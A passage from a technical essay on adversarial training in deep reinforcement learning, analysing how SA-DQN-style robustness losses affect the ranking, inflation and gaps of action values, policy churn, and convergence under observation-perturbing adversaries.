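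The hinge could explain some of the disorder. Many Atari games have actions with almost the same effect, such as moving right with and without firing. Accurate values for two such actions would be nearly equal, but the hinge requires a gap between the top-ranked action and every other. If one of the two ranks first, the hinge lowers the other's value until a third action is closest to the top, and then lowers that one too. The lower-ranked actions end up with similar values, and small errors determine their order. A much worse action may then rank second while the near-equivalent of the top action ranks last.

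This would make the second-ranked action more harmful to performance, and the worst-ranked action less harmful, than in a standard agent, as Korkmaz found. But pushing the values of the lower-ranked actions together should at most make their order arbitrary, so it doesn't explain why the worst-ranked action consistently did less harm than the second-ranked one. Nobody has yet tested this explanation, for example by checking whether this reversal disappears in games without near-duplicate actions. Freeway is a partial check because the player can only move up, move down or wait, and the reversal occurs there too.

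Korkmaz calls knowledge about untaken actions "counterfactual" and compares it with findings from brain-imaging studies, in which a region of the human brain encoded the values of both chosen and unchosen options. Korkmaz argues that standard reinforcement learning is therefore aligned with human decision-making, and that adversarial training breaks this alignment by losing that knowledge. The Atari experiments include no human data, so they support only the narrower claim about the order of the action values.

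### Overestimated values

Korkmaz also found that the adversarially trained networks gave their top-ranked actions higher values than the standard networks did, although the agents obtained similar scores. RADIAL showed the same tendency in the supplementary results. Since an action value is a prediction of return, agents with similar returns should have similar values, so Korkmaz infers that the adversarially trained networks' values are too high.

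That inference is reasonable but indirect. Agents with similar scores can have different discounted returns, because at $\gamma = 0.99$ a reward 100 steps away counts for only 0.37 of its size. An agent that scores its points sooner should have higher values. It is also possible that the standard network's values are too low. A direct test would compare each network's predictions with the discounted rewards its agent later collected.

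There is a simple way in which the hinge could inflate values. At a weight of $\kappa = 0.01$, an active hinge pushes the top-ranked action up about as hard as a temporal-difference error of 0.01 pulls it back down. Suppose these forces balance in every state, so that each top value settles 0.01 above its target. The target already includes the next state's inflated value, so the total overestimate $e$ satisfies

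$$e = 0.01 + 0.99\,e$$

which gives $e = 1$. A push of 0.01 has grown a hundredfold. This is an upper estimate, because the hinge stops pushing wherever the top-ranked action already has the required margin.

Inflation of this kind would do little harm by itself. The targets for the other actions also include the next state's inflated value, so those actions are overestimated by about 0.99 and the order of the actions barely changes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015), which introduced double DQN, notes that raising all values by the same amount preserves the preferences between actions, so there is no reason to expect a worse policy. It also showed that overestimation can occur whenever action values are inaccurate, whatever the source of the error, because taking the maximum favours estimates that are too high. Overestimation in an adversarially trained network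 may therefore result from other errors rather than directly from the adversarial loss.

### Wider action gaps

Korkmaz's third measurement was the action gap, the difference between the two highest action values in a state. Because the adversarially trained networks have inflated values, Korkmaz normalised the values before comparing the best, second-ranked and worst-ranked actions over a series of states. The action gap was wider after adversarial training.

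Earlier researchers had suggested that widening the action gap reduces overestimation, and some designed new update rules for that purpose. Korkmaz's networks, however, have both wide gaps and high values. These findings are at least partly compatible, because training can widen the gap either by lowering the second-ranked action's value, which cannot inflate the maximum, or by raising the top-ranked action's value, which does. Either change reduces the hinge term. Korkmaz concludes that training should widen the gap only as far as it can without changing the order of the other actions.

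The wider gaps are consistent with only part of the forced-action results. A network with a wide gap predicts that taking its second-ranked action will reduce performance, and in Korkmaz's tests it did. But the network values its worst-ranked action even lower, and forcing that action reduced performance less than forcing the second-ranked one.

### Accuracy against stability in a linear model

The 2026 paper has two main theoretical results, both proving that a problem exists by constructing an example. In the first, Korkmaz shows that accurate values can be incompatible with robustness when the value function is linear, meaning that each action's value changes at a constant rate as the observation moves in a straight line. Robustness here means that no observation in the perturbation ball changes the top-ranked action.

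The example has two actions and two states, which are a distance of 1 apart. In state 1, action 1 is worth $\varepsilon/10$ (0.005 when $\varepsilon = 0.05$) and action 2 is worth 0. In state 2, action 1 is worth 0.8 and action 2 is worth 1.0.

A linear function that has the right values in both states must change evenly between them. On the way from state 1 to state 2, the value of action 1 rises from 0.005 to 0.8 and that of action 2 rises from 0 to 1.0. The two lines cross at a distance of

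$$\frac{\varepsilon}{2+\varepsilon} \approx 0.024$$

from state 1, well inside the perturbation ball of radius 0.05. An adversary can therefore make action 2 look better in state 1, and every linear function with accurate values has this weakness.

A linear function can avoid this problem if its values are inaccurate. Korkmaz changes the estimates in state 1 to 0.8 for action 1 and 0.7 for action 2. Action 1 now has the same value everywhere between the states, and action 2's value exceeds it only after a third of the way to state 2. The function ranks the actions correctly in both states and is robust at this $\varepsilon$, but its estimate for action 1 in state 1 is 160 times the true value.

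The adversary gains very little in this example, because switching from action 1 to action 2 in state 1 lowers the value by only 0.005, while other values are as high as 1. Korkmaz's definition of robustness counts every change of the top-ranked action as a failure, however little value is lost. A loss like RADIAL's, which weights each possible mistake by how much it is estimated to reduce the value, would give this one almost no weight.

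The conflict also depends on the model being linear. A neural network could be both robust and accurate in both states by keeping the two values almost constant near state 1 and letting them rise farther from it. This fits the proof by Li and colleagues that ordinary optimal behaviour is also optimal under attack if all the observations in a ball have the same best action. That condition can hold here because the ball around state 1 doesn't reach state 2, so the obstacle is that a straight line can't bend. Real networks are far more flexible, but limited size and training may still cause a milder form of the problem.

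### A lower loss for values in the wrong order

Korkmaz's other example concerns the hinge itself, without the cap $-c$. In this decision problem, the total loss is lower for a misordered value function than for the true one. The result holds for a range of settings.

There are two states and three actions, and every action leads to the other state. The discount factor is $\gamma = 0.9$. In state 1, action 1 earns a reward of 0.10, action 2 earns −0.80 and action 3 earns −0.79. State 2 is the same except that actions 1 and 2 swap rewards. Always taking the best action earns 0.10 per step, for a discounted total of $0.10/(1-0.9) = 1$. In state 1, the true values of the three actions are therefore 1, $-0.80 + 0.9 = 0.10$ and $-0.79 + 0.9 = 0.11$. Korkmaz calls the two small values $\eta$ and $\delta$.

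The agent observes state 1 as the vector $(1,\, 0.10,\, 0.11)$ and state 2 as $(0.10,\, 1,\, 0.11)$. Its value function has one weight vector per action, and an action's value is the dot product of its weight vector and the observation. If action 1's weights are $(1,0,0)$, action 2's are $(0,1,0)$ and action 3's are $(0,0,1)$, all the values are exactly right.

The adversary may move the observation by up to $\varepsilon = 0.1$ in any direction. In state 1 it does best by moving towards action 3's weights and away from action 1's, which improves action 3's position by $0.1 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 0.141$. The hinge term for state 1 is the resulting lead of action 3 over action 1:

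$$0.11 - 1 + 0.141 = -0.749$$

State 2 contributes the same amount, so the regulariser, which is the adversarial part of the loss, is −1.497. The temporal-difference loss is zero because the values are exact.

Now increase the weights of actions 1 and 2 by 6% and decrease those of action 3 by 6% ($\lambda = 0.06$). The values in state 1 become 1.06, 0.106 and 0.1034. Action 1 is still first, but action 2 has overtaken action 3 and is now the adversary's best choice of rival. The hinge term is

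$$0.106 - 1.06 + 0.150 = -0.804$$

and the regulariser for both states is −1.608, a fall of 0.111. The new values no longer match their targets. In each state, the errors for the three actions are about 0.006, 0.048 and 0.061, which gives a mean squared error of 0.002. The total loss falls by 0.109, so it favours values that are too high for the best action and in the wrong order for the other two.

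However, the wrong order contributes nothing to the improvement. To separate the two changes, the last column of this table keeps the 6% increases for actions 1 and 2 but leaves action 3's weights unchanged.

| | True values | Too high and misordered | Too high, right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 in state 1 | 1.000 | 1.060 | 1.060 |
| Action 2 in state 1 | 0.100 | 0.106 | 0.106 |
| Action 3 in state 1 | 0.110 | 0.103 | 0.110 |
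| Regulariser | −1.4972 | −1.6082 | −1.6082 |
| Temporal-difference loss | 0 | 0.0020 | 0.0018 |
| Total loss | −1.4972 | −1.6062 | −1.6064 |

The regulariser is the same in the last two columns because in both, action 2 is the highest-valued alternative to the best action at the worst observation. Lowering the value of action 3 therefore only increases the temporal-difference loss. Of the three value functions, the one with the lowest total loss overestimates the best action but ranks the actions correctly. Korkmaz's theorem is still correct, since it requires only that some misordered function has a lower loss than the true one. The theorem does not imply that training would end at a misordered function, and in this example an optimiser could reduce the loss further by restoring the correct order.

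### The missing cap and the weight of the loss

The published SA-DQN loss includes the cap that this theorem leaves out. With the true values, action 1's value exceeds every other action's by at least 0.749, even at the worst observation. For any $c$ below that, such as 0.1, the capped hinge is $-c$ in every column of the table, so the columns differ only in their temporal-difference loss. The true values then have the lowest total loss, so the example no longer holds.

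With the cap, the hinge loss distorts action values only in states where the margin is too small. The best and second-best actions have similar values in these states, so the estimates there may matter a great deal for choosing the right action. Korkmaz's theorem doesn't cover the capped loss in these states.

The result also depends on the weight of the adversarial loss. The theorem adds the regulariser at full strength. At a weight of 0.01, the middle of the three that Zhang and colleagues tried, the 0.111 fall in the regulariser lowers the total loss by only 0.0011. This is less than the 0.0020 increase in the temporal-difference loss, so the true values again have the lower total loss. A misordered function can still have a lower total loss than the true values at this weight if the suboptimal actions are closer in value. With true values of 0.100 and 0.104, changing the function's weights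 by 2.5% is enough to reverse the two actions, and the total loss falls slightly. At smaller weights of the adversarial loss, the two actions have to be even closer for this to happen, so it matters less which one the network ranks higher.

The theorem only weakly explains the Atari results. It describes small reorderings between actions of almost equal value, but in Korkmaz's forced-action tests, the order of the second-ranked and worst-ranked actions substantially affected the score. The theorem also doesn't apply to CAR-DQN, where the same pattern appeared. The claim that adversarial training misorders suboptimal actions is therefore better supported by the measurements than by the proof.

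### Wrong values and learning speed

A network can rank its suboptimal actions in the wrong order without affecting its play. In Zhang and colleagues' tests without an attack, SA-DQN trained with gradient search scored 1,245 in BankHeist and 33.9 in Freeway, while standard DQN scored 1,308 and 34.0. If the SA-DQN networks had the same kind of disorder that Korkmaz found, it had little effect on their scores, since their agents rarely used the lower part of the ranking.

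The disorder doesn't necessarily slow learning either. The target in Q-learning uses only the highest value in the next state, so errors in the lower values don't spread to other states as long as those values stay below the maximum. A DQN agent usually explores by occasionally choosing an action uniformly at random, which doesn't depend on the ranking. A wrong value hinders learning when it belongs to the action that is actually best, as when the robot at the fork underestimated the value of turning right.

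Korkmaz forced actions on trained agents, so the areas and value estimates come from the end of training. We can't tell from them whether the disorder was present from the first updates, when many greedy actions are still wrong, or developed after the agent already played well.

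## Why a greedy policy becomes harder to change

Early in training, a Q-network ranks the wrong action first in many states, and the agent improves by reversing those rankings. SA-DQN's hinge term opposes these reversals by favoring whichever action the network currently ranks first. According to the lock-in argument, the term delays the reversals and, if strong enough, prevents them.

Because the hinge is capped, it acts only once learning has narrowed the wrong action's lead, shortly before the ranking would change. In the three-action state used earlier, the perturbation reduces A's lead over B by 0.3, from 0.20 to −0.10. If the perturbation always reduces the lead by this much and $c = 0.1$, the hinge acts whenever A's lead at the true observation is below 0.4.

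### A toy model of the reversal

The following model is only an illustration, and its numbers are arbitrary. Let $g$ be the wrong greedy action's lead over a better action, as the network estimates it. The lead starts at 1, but its true value is −0.5, so the other action is really better by 0.5. Standard training shrinks the error in proportion to its size, and the adversarial loss adds a constant push $b$ in favour of the greedy action:

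$$\frac{dg}{dt} = -(g + 0.5) + b$$

The ranking flips when $g$ reaches zero. If $b$ is below 0.5, this happens at time

$$t = \ln\frac{1.5 - b}{0.5 - b}$$

Without a push, the policy switches to the better action at time 1.10. With $b = 0.3$ it switches at 1.79, about 63% later. With $b = 0.6$ it never switches, because $g$ settles at 0.1. The estimates then stop changing, so training looks finished even though the better action is still ranked second.

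The push can permanently stop the policy from switching to a better action only if that action's advantage is smaller than the push, $b$. Here the better action is worth 0.5 more, so any $b$ below 0.5 delays the switch without preventing it. Each permanent mistake therefore loses at most $b$, but an agent that makes such mistakes in many states could still lose a lot of return.

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced RADIAL, which weights its push by the estimated difference between the actions. A simplified version in the toy model replaces $b$ with $b \times g$. The push then weakens as the estimated difference shrinks, and the ranking flips at 1.25 for $b = 0.3$ and at 1.47 for $b = 0.6$. For any $b$ below 1, the ranking eventually flips, however large the initial lead.

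The table also includes capped versions, in which the push acts only when the lead is below 0.4.

| Push in favour of the greedy action | Flip time, $b = 0.3$ | Flip time, $b = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Constant | 1.79 | never |
| Constant, capped | 1.61 | never |
| Proportional to the lead | 1.25 | 1.47 |
| Proportional to the lead, capped | 1.15 | 1.20 |

The cap shortens the delay, but the action stays locked in at $b = 0.6$ because a lead of 0.1 is well within the range where the push acts.

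After a flip, the same push favours the better action. Suppose an experimenter counts the better action as learned only once it leads by 0.4. Without a push, that takes until time 2.71. With a constant push of 0.3, it takes until 2.48, because faster learning after the flip more than makes up for the delay before it. Whether the loss slows or speeds up learning can therefore depend on the criterion used.

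Noisy training would tend to escape this particular trap. With a constant push of 0.6, the gap can settle with either the wrong action ahead by 0.1 or the better one ahead by 1.1. A random jump of just over 0.1 is enough to correct the ranking, while undoing the correction takes a jump of more than 1.1.

### How often the agent tries the better action

Zhang and colleagues weighted their hinge by at most 0.02, far below a push of 0.6. But even a small weight could matter, because the hinge acts in every sampled state, while the task loss corrects the better action's value only when the agent has tried that action.

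Suppose the agent takes the better action in a share $p$ of its visits to the state, and the greedy action's value is already accurate. With a quadratic task loss, the average correction to the gap is $p\,(g + 0.5)$ per visit, and the hinge's push against it is $\kappa$. Dividing both by $p$ gives the toy model with

$$b = \frac{\kappa}{p}$$

At $\kappa = 0.01$, an agent that tries the better action in 10% of its visits has $b = 0.1$, which delays learning only slightly. If it tries that action in 1% of its visits, $b$ is 1 and the wrong action stays ranked first. Without the hinge, the agent would still correct the ranking at 1%, but it would need ten times as many visits as at 10%.

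This estimate probably exaggerates the danger. A neural network shares weights between states, so evidence about an action in one state also changes its value in similar states. Zhang and colleagues used prioritised replay, which samples transitions with large errors more often and so raises the effective $p$ for an underestimated action. They also trained their Atari agents without the hinge for the first 1.5 million of 6 million steps, when most greedy actions are likely to be wrong, and then gradually enlarged the perturbation ball over the next 4 million.

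The share $p$ depends on the policy. An agent whose greedy action stays the same keeps collecting evidence about that action and little about the others, so errors in the other actions' values last longer. If the disorder that Korkmaz found in trained agents is already present early in training, any action that replaces the greedy one may be a poor choice.

*Approximate Next Policy Sampling* (2026) describes a case where missing data causes lasting harm without an adversary. A PPO agent learning Four Rooms, a small navigation task, changes its policy immediately, based on early value estimates with large errors. The new policy avoids the bottom room and the left wall, so the agent never gathers the data that would correct its value estimates there. Its performance deteriorates around iteration 80.

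The alternative algorithm in that paper changes the policy more slowly. It keeps its target policy fixed until the value estimates have nearly stopped changing, and it reaches the optimal policy. The example supports the claim that missing data can trap an agent, but here the agent got trapped because its policy changed too soon.

### Update rules that widen the action gap

Other researchers have studied a similar push for its own sake. Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues (2015), in *Increasing the Action Gap*, analysed update rules that deliberately lower the values of actions the network doesn't rank first. One of them, a version of an older method called advantage learning, changes the Q-learning target as follows:

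$$\text{new target} = \text{ordinary target} - \alpha\,\big[\max_{b} Q(s,b) - Q(s,a)\big]$$

The greedy action's target stays the same, while every other action's target falls by $\alpha$ times the gap between its estimated value and the greedy action's. If A's estimate is 1.00 and B's is 0.80, then $\alpha = 0.9$ lowers B's target by 0.18, even if B is actually better. This reduction equals the proportional push in the toy model, with $b = \alpha$.

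Bellemare and colleagues proved that such a rule still leads to an optimal greedy policy if it never raises a target and never lowers one by more than $\alpha$ times the current gap, for some fixed $\alpha$ below 1. The best action may lose value at first while a wrong action is greedy, but it can't stay undervalued forever. The proof assumes that the agent can represent every value exactly, as in a table. They also showed that a rule that subtracts more than the whole gap can fail to reach the optimal value.

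SA-DQN's hinge doesn't meet these conditions. It raises the greedy action's value as well as lowering the competing action's. Its push also stays equally strong as the gap closes, so just before a reversal the push is larger than any fixed fraction of the gap. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out SA-DQN getting stuck, though this doesn't prove that it does.

The reason for widening gaps is that small estimation errors can reverse small ones. Bellemare and colleagues give the example of an agent that can repeatedly eat cake or abstain. Eating brings an immediate reward, but half the time it leads to a permanently bad state. Abstaining is better, but only by a tiny amount, because the value of eating assumes that the agent does it once and then abstains for good. An estimation error as small as that difference can make the agent eat cake every time. *Fast Convergence of Policy Regret in Learning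 Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) attributes to Farahmand the general point that moderate errors in the values need not change the agent's choice if the best action is well separated from the second best.

Wider gaps helped when Bellemare and colleagues used a related gap-widening rule to compute policies for a simulated bicycle, which had to stay upright and reach a goal a kilometre away. They stored the values on a grid of points, and the policies had to interpolate between them. With the gap-widening rule, the bicycle stayed upright and reached the goal after fewer iterations than with ordinary updates, which at first produced policies that circled the goal forever.

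They then replaced only the update rule in DQN and trained agents on 60 Atari games for 100 million frames each. Advantage learning scored significantly higher than ordinary DQN in 37 games and significantly lower in one. The median improvement across games was 8.4%, and the average was 27.0%. Pushing towards the current greedy action, including when it is wrong, can therefore improve deep reinforcement learning overall, at least when the push shrinks as the gap shrinks.

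### The cost of widening gaps too early

Advantage learning can also slow convergence. Zhang, Gan and Tan (2022), in *Robust Action Gap Increasing with Clipped Advantage Learning*, derived a bound on how far the policy can fall short of the optimal one after $K$ iterations:

$$\|V^* - V^{\pi_{K+1}}\|_\infty \le \frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\Big[\,2\gamma^K V_{\max} + \alpha\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\gamma^{K-k-1}\,\|\Delta_k\|_\infty\Big]$$

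The term with $V_{\max}$, the largest possible value, shrinks with every iteration, as it does for ordinary updates. The sum is the part that advantage learning adds. In each state, $\Delta_k$ is the greedy action's estimated lead over the truly best action at iteration $k$, so it is zero wherever the greedy action is right. Every iteration with a wrong greedy action in any state adds to the sum, and each contribution then shrinks by a factor of $\gamma$ per iteration.

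This is the closest existing result to the lock-in argument, but it is an upper bound, and a larger upper bound doesn't guarantee slower learning. Zhang, Gan and Tan therefore tested the effect on a chain of 11 states. The agent starts in the middle and chooses to move left or right, but 30% of the time it moves the opposite way. States to the right of the middle give a reward of 1. States to the left give −1, except the leftmost, which gives 3. Always choosing left is optimal, but early value estimates are higher for moving right, where rewards are easy to reach. After 10 iterations, the greedy action was still "right" in seven of the 11 states.

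| Update rule | Iterations to reach the optimal policy | Mean action gap at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78 | 1.65 |
| Advantage learning | 138 | 163.33 |
| Clipped advantage learning | 113 | 15.71 |

Advantage learning took 77% more iterations than ordinary updates and ended with gaps about a hundred times as wide. The experiment used a perfect model of the chain, so the values had no estimation errors and the wider gaps, which protect against such errors, had no benefit.

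The clipped version, Zhang, Gan and Tan's own proposal, lowers an action's target only when that action's value is close to the highest, and otherwise uses the ordinary update. Like SA-DQN with its cap, it pushes only when the gap is small. But the clipped push also shrinks as the gap closes, as in the last row of the toy table, while the hinge's push does not.

In tests on six small video games, with five training runs per method, deep networks trained with advantage learning scored 20% higher on average than DQN, and those trained with the clipped version scored 46% higher. In Breakout, advantage learning scored 5% lower than DQN, while the clipped version scored 92% higher. In Seaquest and Space Invaders, the clipped version's value estimates converged more slowly than DQN's, but its scores were higher.

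Zhang, Gan and Tan suggest clipping more heavily early in training, when the greedy action is often wrong, and widening all gaps later, when it is mostly right. The argument for adding an adversarial loss late in training is similar.

### Greedy actions change all the time

In the toy model, the gap moves smoothly and the ranking flips once. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) found that real Q-networks behave very differently. They trained two kinds of agent on 15 Atari games and compared the networks' greedy actions before and after a single gradient update, using states from the agents' stored experience. One update changed the greedy action in about 9% of states for a double DQN agent, and in about 6% for R2D2, a larger agent with memory. They also asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it takes to change the greedy action in 10% of states,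 and the median guess was 1,000.

If each update changes the greedy action in about 10% of states, an agent that makes ten million updates changes its greedy action about a million times in each state. Most of these changes can't be improvements. In Pong, each update still changed about 5% of greedy actions after the agent had stopped getting better. Schaul and colleagues call this rapid change policy churn. They think it arises because each noisy update to a neural network affects the values of all actions in all states.

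Churn makes permanent lock-in less likely. A wrong action with a lead of 0.1 won't keep it for long if unrelated updates regularly shift the gap by more than that. A hinge could still reduce the share of time that the better action ranks first, or reduce the churn itself. In Schaul and colleagues' tests, advantage learning widened the gaps and substantially reduced churn.

Less churn in the greedy policy could reduce exploration. To test this, Schaul and colleagues trained double DQN agents in four ways. The ordinary agent took a random action 1% of the time and otherwise followed its latest network. Removing the random actions often made little difference, because the changing greedy policy already produced varied experience. Making the agent act on an older copy of its network, refreshed only every 120,000 frames, sometimes lowered its score even with random actions. Making both changes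 caused performance to collapse in most games.

These results support the claim that a fixed greedy policy gathers too little evidence, but the policy needs to change far less than it normally does. Most of the benefit remained when the acting network was refreshed about once every 1,000 updates. Agents trained with advantage learning also learned successfully without random actions, despite their lower churn. An adversarial loss would therefore have to reduce churn drastically to harm exploration.

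Reducing churn can even speed up learning. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (Tang and Berseth, 2024) describes how an update on one batch of states accidentally changes values and greedy actions in other states, which distorts the next update. The paper's method, CHAIN, draws a second batch at each step and penalises changes in the network's outputs on that batch. CHAIN improved sample efficiency or final performance in several settings, including small Atari-like games and simulated robots.

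CHAIN compares the network's outputs for the same state before and after an update, while an adversarial loss compares its outputs for nearby observations under the same weights. A network could choose one action throughout a perturbation ball and then, after a single update, choose a different action throughout it. A policy that is robust to perturbations is therefore not necessarily slow to change.

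Nobody appears to have published measurements of how often greedy actions change during adversarial training. Schaul and colleagues did not use an adversarial loss, and Korkmaz measured action gaps only in trained agents. The basic measurement would be easy to make by training the same agent with and without the hinge and counting the changes after each update. But a lower count could simply mean fewer pointless changes. A better test would measure how long each wrong greedy action lasts with and without the hinge. It would use a game small enough to compute the true values, such as Catch, which Schaul and colleagues used for this reason.

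## What convergence theory says about policy gradients under an adversary

Policy-gradient methods don't need to preserve a ranking of actions, so the lock-in argument doesn't apply to them directly. They can still stop at a first-order stationary policy that performs poorly. How much an adversary worsens this problem depends partly on whether the best policy without an attack is also the best under attack.

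### Does a best robust policy exist?

In an ordinary Markov decision process, at least one policy is best from every state. Zhang and colleagues proved that there may be no such policy when an adversary can alter what the agent observes. Suppose a robot starts at one of two forks. Turning left earns 1 at the first fork, turning right earns 1 at the second, and a wrong turn earns nothing. The adversary can make either fork look like the other, so no policy is best from both.

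A robot that turns the correct way at each fork earns 1 at each without an attack and 0 at each under attack. Always turning left guarantees 1 at the first fork but earns 0 at the second, and always turning right does the reverse. A policy that was best from every state would have to guarantee 1 at both forks, which is impossible. Tossing a coin earns an average of 0.5 at each fork, and no deterministic policy guarantees that much at both. This illustrates another of their theorems, that under attack there may be no deterministic policy that matches a random one.

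The existence problem disappears in this example if the objective is an average over starting states, as it usually is in training. If both forks are equally likely, the highest average the robot can guarantee is 0.5, which it gets with any policy that ignores what it sees. The two objectives still conflict, because the best policy without an attack averages 1 but can average 0 under attack.

The conflict arises because the adversary can hide the information that determines the right action. Li and colleagues (2024) rule this out with a "consistency assumption", that a perturbation never changes the best action. The ordinary optimal policy then takes the same action throughout each ball, so an attack doesn't change its behaviour or its return. No other policy can get a higher return than this, with or without an attack, so a best robust policy exists and the ordinary optimal policy is one.

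### How plausible is the assumption?

Taken literally, the assumption is very restrictive. If the possible states form one connected region, the balls around them overlap in a chain, so the same action must be optimal everywhere. In a task where the optimal action depends on the state, the assumption can hold only if states that need different actions are more than $\varepsilon$ apart.

This assumption is plausible for video games. When the ball in Pong moves, some pixels change by far more than the 1/255 the attacker is allowed, so an attack cannot turn one real frame into another. A robot's joint angles and speeds vary continuously, so a slightly wrong reading is often the correct reading for a nearby state. The best torque usually varies with the state too, so the assumption can hold only approximately for robots.

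Li and colleagues proved that, if the optimal values are continuous almost everywhere, exceptions occur only within about $\varepsilon$ of a tie between optimal actions or a discontinuity in the values. They estimate that these exceptions occupy a share of the state space of order $\varepsilon^d$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. That estimate is right for isolated points, but the boundary between two actions is usually a line or surface, and the region around it is larger. In a unit square with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the region around one point covers 0.03% of the area, while the region around a straight line across the square covers 2%.

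An agent may also visit these regions often. In pole balancing, the best push changes direction near the upright position, where a good policy keeps the pole. A single mistake there reduces the return only slightly because the two actions have nearly equal values, but an adversary can cause one at every step.

In their later paper on policy optimisation, Li and colleagues avoid the problem by defining the adversary so that it can use only perturbations that leave the optimal action unchanged. The two objectives therefore share an optimum. Their experiments, however, use ordinary perturbation balls on simulated robots.

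### Evaluating a policy is easier than improving it

For a fixed policy, an adversary doesn't slow the convergence of the value estimates. Zhang and colleagues prove that these estimates converge by showing that the update is a contraction, meaning it brings any two sets of estimates closer together. Each sweep through the states multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, as in ordinary policy evaluation. With $\gamma = 0.99$, about 230 sweeps are enough to reduce the error tenfold with or without the adversary, though each sweep takes longer with one because it includes a search for the worst observation.

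This guarantee doesn't extend to finding the best policy. Li and colleagues studied a robust version of the Q-learning update, which finds the greedy action at each false observation and then uses that action's value in the true state. They showed that this update is not a contraction.

Suppose action A is worth 1 in the true state and B is worth 0, while at the false observation the network estimates 0.51 for A and 0.50 for B. The greedy action at the false observation is A, so the update uses A's value in the true state, which is 1. If B's estimate at the false observation rises by 0.02, the greedy action there becomes B and the update uses 0. A change of 0.02 in one estimate has changed the result by 1, whereas in the ordinary update, which takes the maximum at the true state, it could change the result by at most 0.02.

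Under the consistency assumption, the ordinary optimal values are a fixed point of the robust update, but repeated updates may not reach them. For smooth environments, Li and colleagues proved that the updates at least approach a suboptimal solution close to the optimal values.

### The max-min objective and its convergence rate

Standard policy optimisation maximises the average return from the starting states, whose distribution is $\mu_0$. The version that Li and colleagues analysed maximises the return under the strongest adversary:

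$$\max_\theta \; \min_\nu \; V^{\pi_\theta \circ \nu}(\mu_0)$$

Here $\pi_\theta \circ \nu$ is the policy acting on the observations that the adversary $\nu$ supplies. If the adversary always shows the true observation, this objective reduces to the standard one.

The algorithm in the proof has an inner and an outer loop. The inner loop collects runs under the current attack and shifts the false observation in each visited state so that actions with high returns become less likely. It repeats this with new runs until no permitted shift is expected to yield a gain above a tolerance $\delta$, or until it reaches a step limit. The outer loop then makes one policy-gradient update using the false observations.

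After $K$ policy updates, the average squared gradient satisfies

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\nabla_\theta V^{\pi_{\theta_k}\circ\nu^*}(\mu_0)\big\|^2 \;\le\; 4\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\Delta L}{K}} \;+\; \frac{2L_{\theta\vartheta}^2\,\delta}{\mu}$$

In the first term, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the gradient estimates, $\Delta$ is the gap between the starting policy's value and the best possible one, and $L$ limits how fast the gradient can change. This term falls as $K^{-1/2}$, the same rate as in standard training, so quadrupling the number of updates $K$ halves it.

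The constants can still make adversarial training slower. The number of updates needed to shrink the bound's first term to a given size is proportional to $\sigma^2 \Delta L$. Under an adversary, $L$ has extra terms because changing the policy also changes the strongest attack. If these terms make $L$ nine times as large, the bound requires nine times as many updates. When the two objectives share an optimum, $\Delta$ is also at least as large as in standard training, since an attack can only lower the starting policy's value.

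The second term comes from solving the adversary's problem imperfectly, and more policy updates don't reduce it. In the denominator, $\mu$ measures how sharply the adversary's objective curves, and $L_{\theta\vartheta}$ measures how strongly the policy's gradient depends on the attack. If the whole bound were $10/\sqrt{K} + 0.1$, it would be 1.1 after 100 updates, 0.2 after 10,000 and 0.11 after a million. Halving $\delta$ would halve the final 0.1 but require a longer search in the inner loop. The theorem counts only policy updates, not the experience and computation used in that search.

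The proof makes several assumptions about smoothness, and Li and colleagues accept that some may not hold for deep networks. One especially restrictive assumption is that, for every action, the estimated return multiplied by the action's log-probability curves upwards as the observation shifts. If all returns are positive, every action's log-probability must curve upwards at once. This is impossible because the probabilities always add up to 1, which makes the average curvature of the log-probabilities zero or negative. The theorem therefore can't apply as written to a task where every return is positive. Li and colleagues suggest weaker conditions that might replace these assumptions, and regard the proof as support for their argument rather than its core.

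Even where the theorem holds, it guarantees only that gradients become small, which can happen under a poor policy. When the robot in the corridor turned right only 1% of the time, its squared gradient was about 0.00006, but its expected return was 1.008 out of a possible 1.8.

### A problem in which the adversary speeds up learning

*Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2019) proves that adversarial training can converge faster than standard training for a simple classifier in supervised learning. The classifier separates two classes with a flat boundary, and at least one such boundary classifies every example correctly. With or without an adversary, gradient descent gradually turns the boundary towards the position with the largest margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest example.

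After $T$ steps, the known bound on the error in the boundary's direction is of order $1/\log T$ for standard training and, apart from logarithmic factors, $1/\sqrt{T}$ for adversarial training. If these rates held exactly with constants of 1, standard training would need about 22,000 steps to reach an error of 0.1 and 485 million to reach 0.05, while adversarial training would need 100 and 400. The loss on clean examples also falls much faster under adversarial training.

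The reason is that the classifier's loss falls exponentially as its confidence grows, so its gradients vanish. Once the classifier labels every example correctly, standard training makes very small updates. Attacks move the examples closer to the decision boundary, which keeps the loss and the gradients larger. Normalised gradient descent also counteracts shrinking gradients, and it converges at a similar rate without an adversary.

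The result requires the perturbation to be smaller than the largest possible margin, and to approach that margin as the planned number of steps grows. If the perturbation is larger than that margin, adversarial training has the same effect as a penalty on large weights, and the speed-up theorem doesn't apply. In a small test on images of the digits 2 and 9, neural networks also learned faster with adversarial training, especially the narrower ones.

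A perturbation smaller than the margin cannot change the correct class, just as an attack cannot change the optimal action under the consistency assumption. But the classifier has two advantages over a reinforcement learning agent. Its loss is convex, so gradient descent can't get trapped at a poor solution, whereas a policy's objective is generally not convex. The classifier's examples and labels also stay fixed, while the agent's training data change with its behaviour.

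### How an adversary can create a trap

Li and colleagues argue that the strongest adversary makes the objective harder to climb. Its attacks never raise a policy's value. They barely lower the value of a robust policy but can greatly lower that of a fragile one. If the path from a poor policy to a good one passes through fragile policies, the adversary turns part of that path into a valley. Gradient ascent can't cross the valley, so it stops at the poor policy.

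One constructed example has two states, poor and good, and two actions, which can be thought of as working and resting. In the poor state, working gives a reward of −0.45 and leads to the good state 30% of the time, while resting gives −0.10 and leads there 1% of the time. In the good state, both actions give a reward of 0.5, but the agent stays there 80% of the time if it works and 1% if it rests. The discount factor is 0.9, and the adversary can show the agent either state in place of the other.

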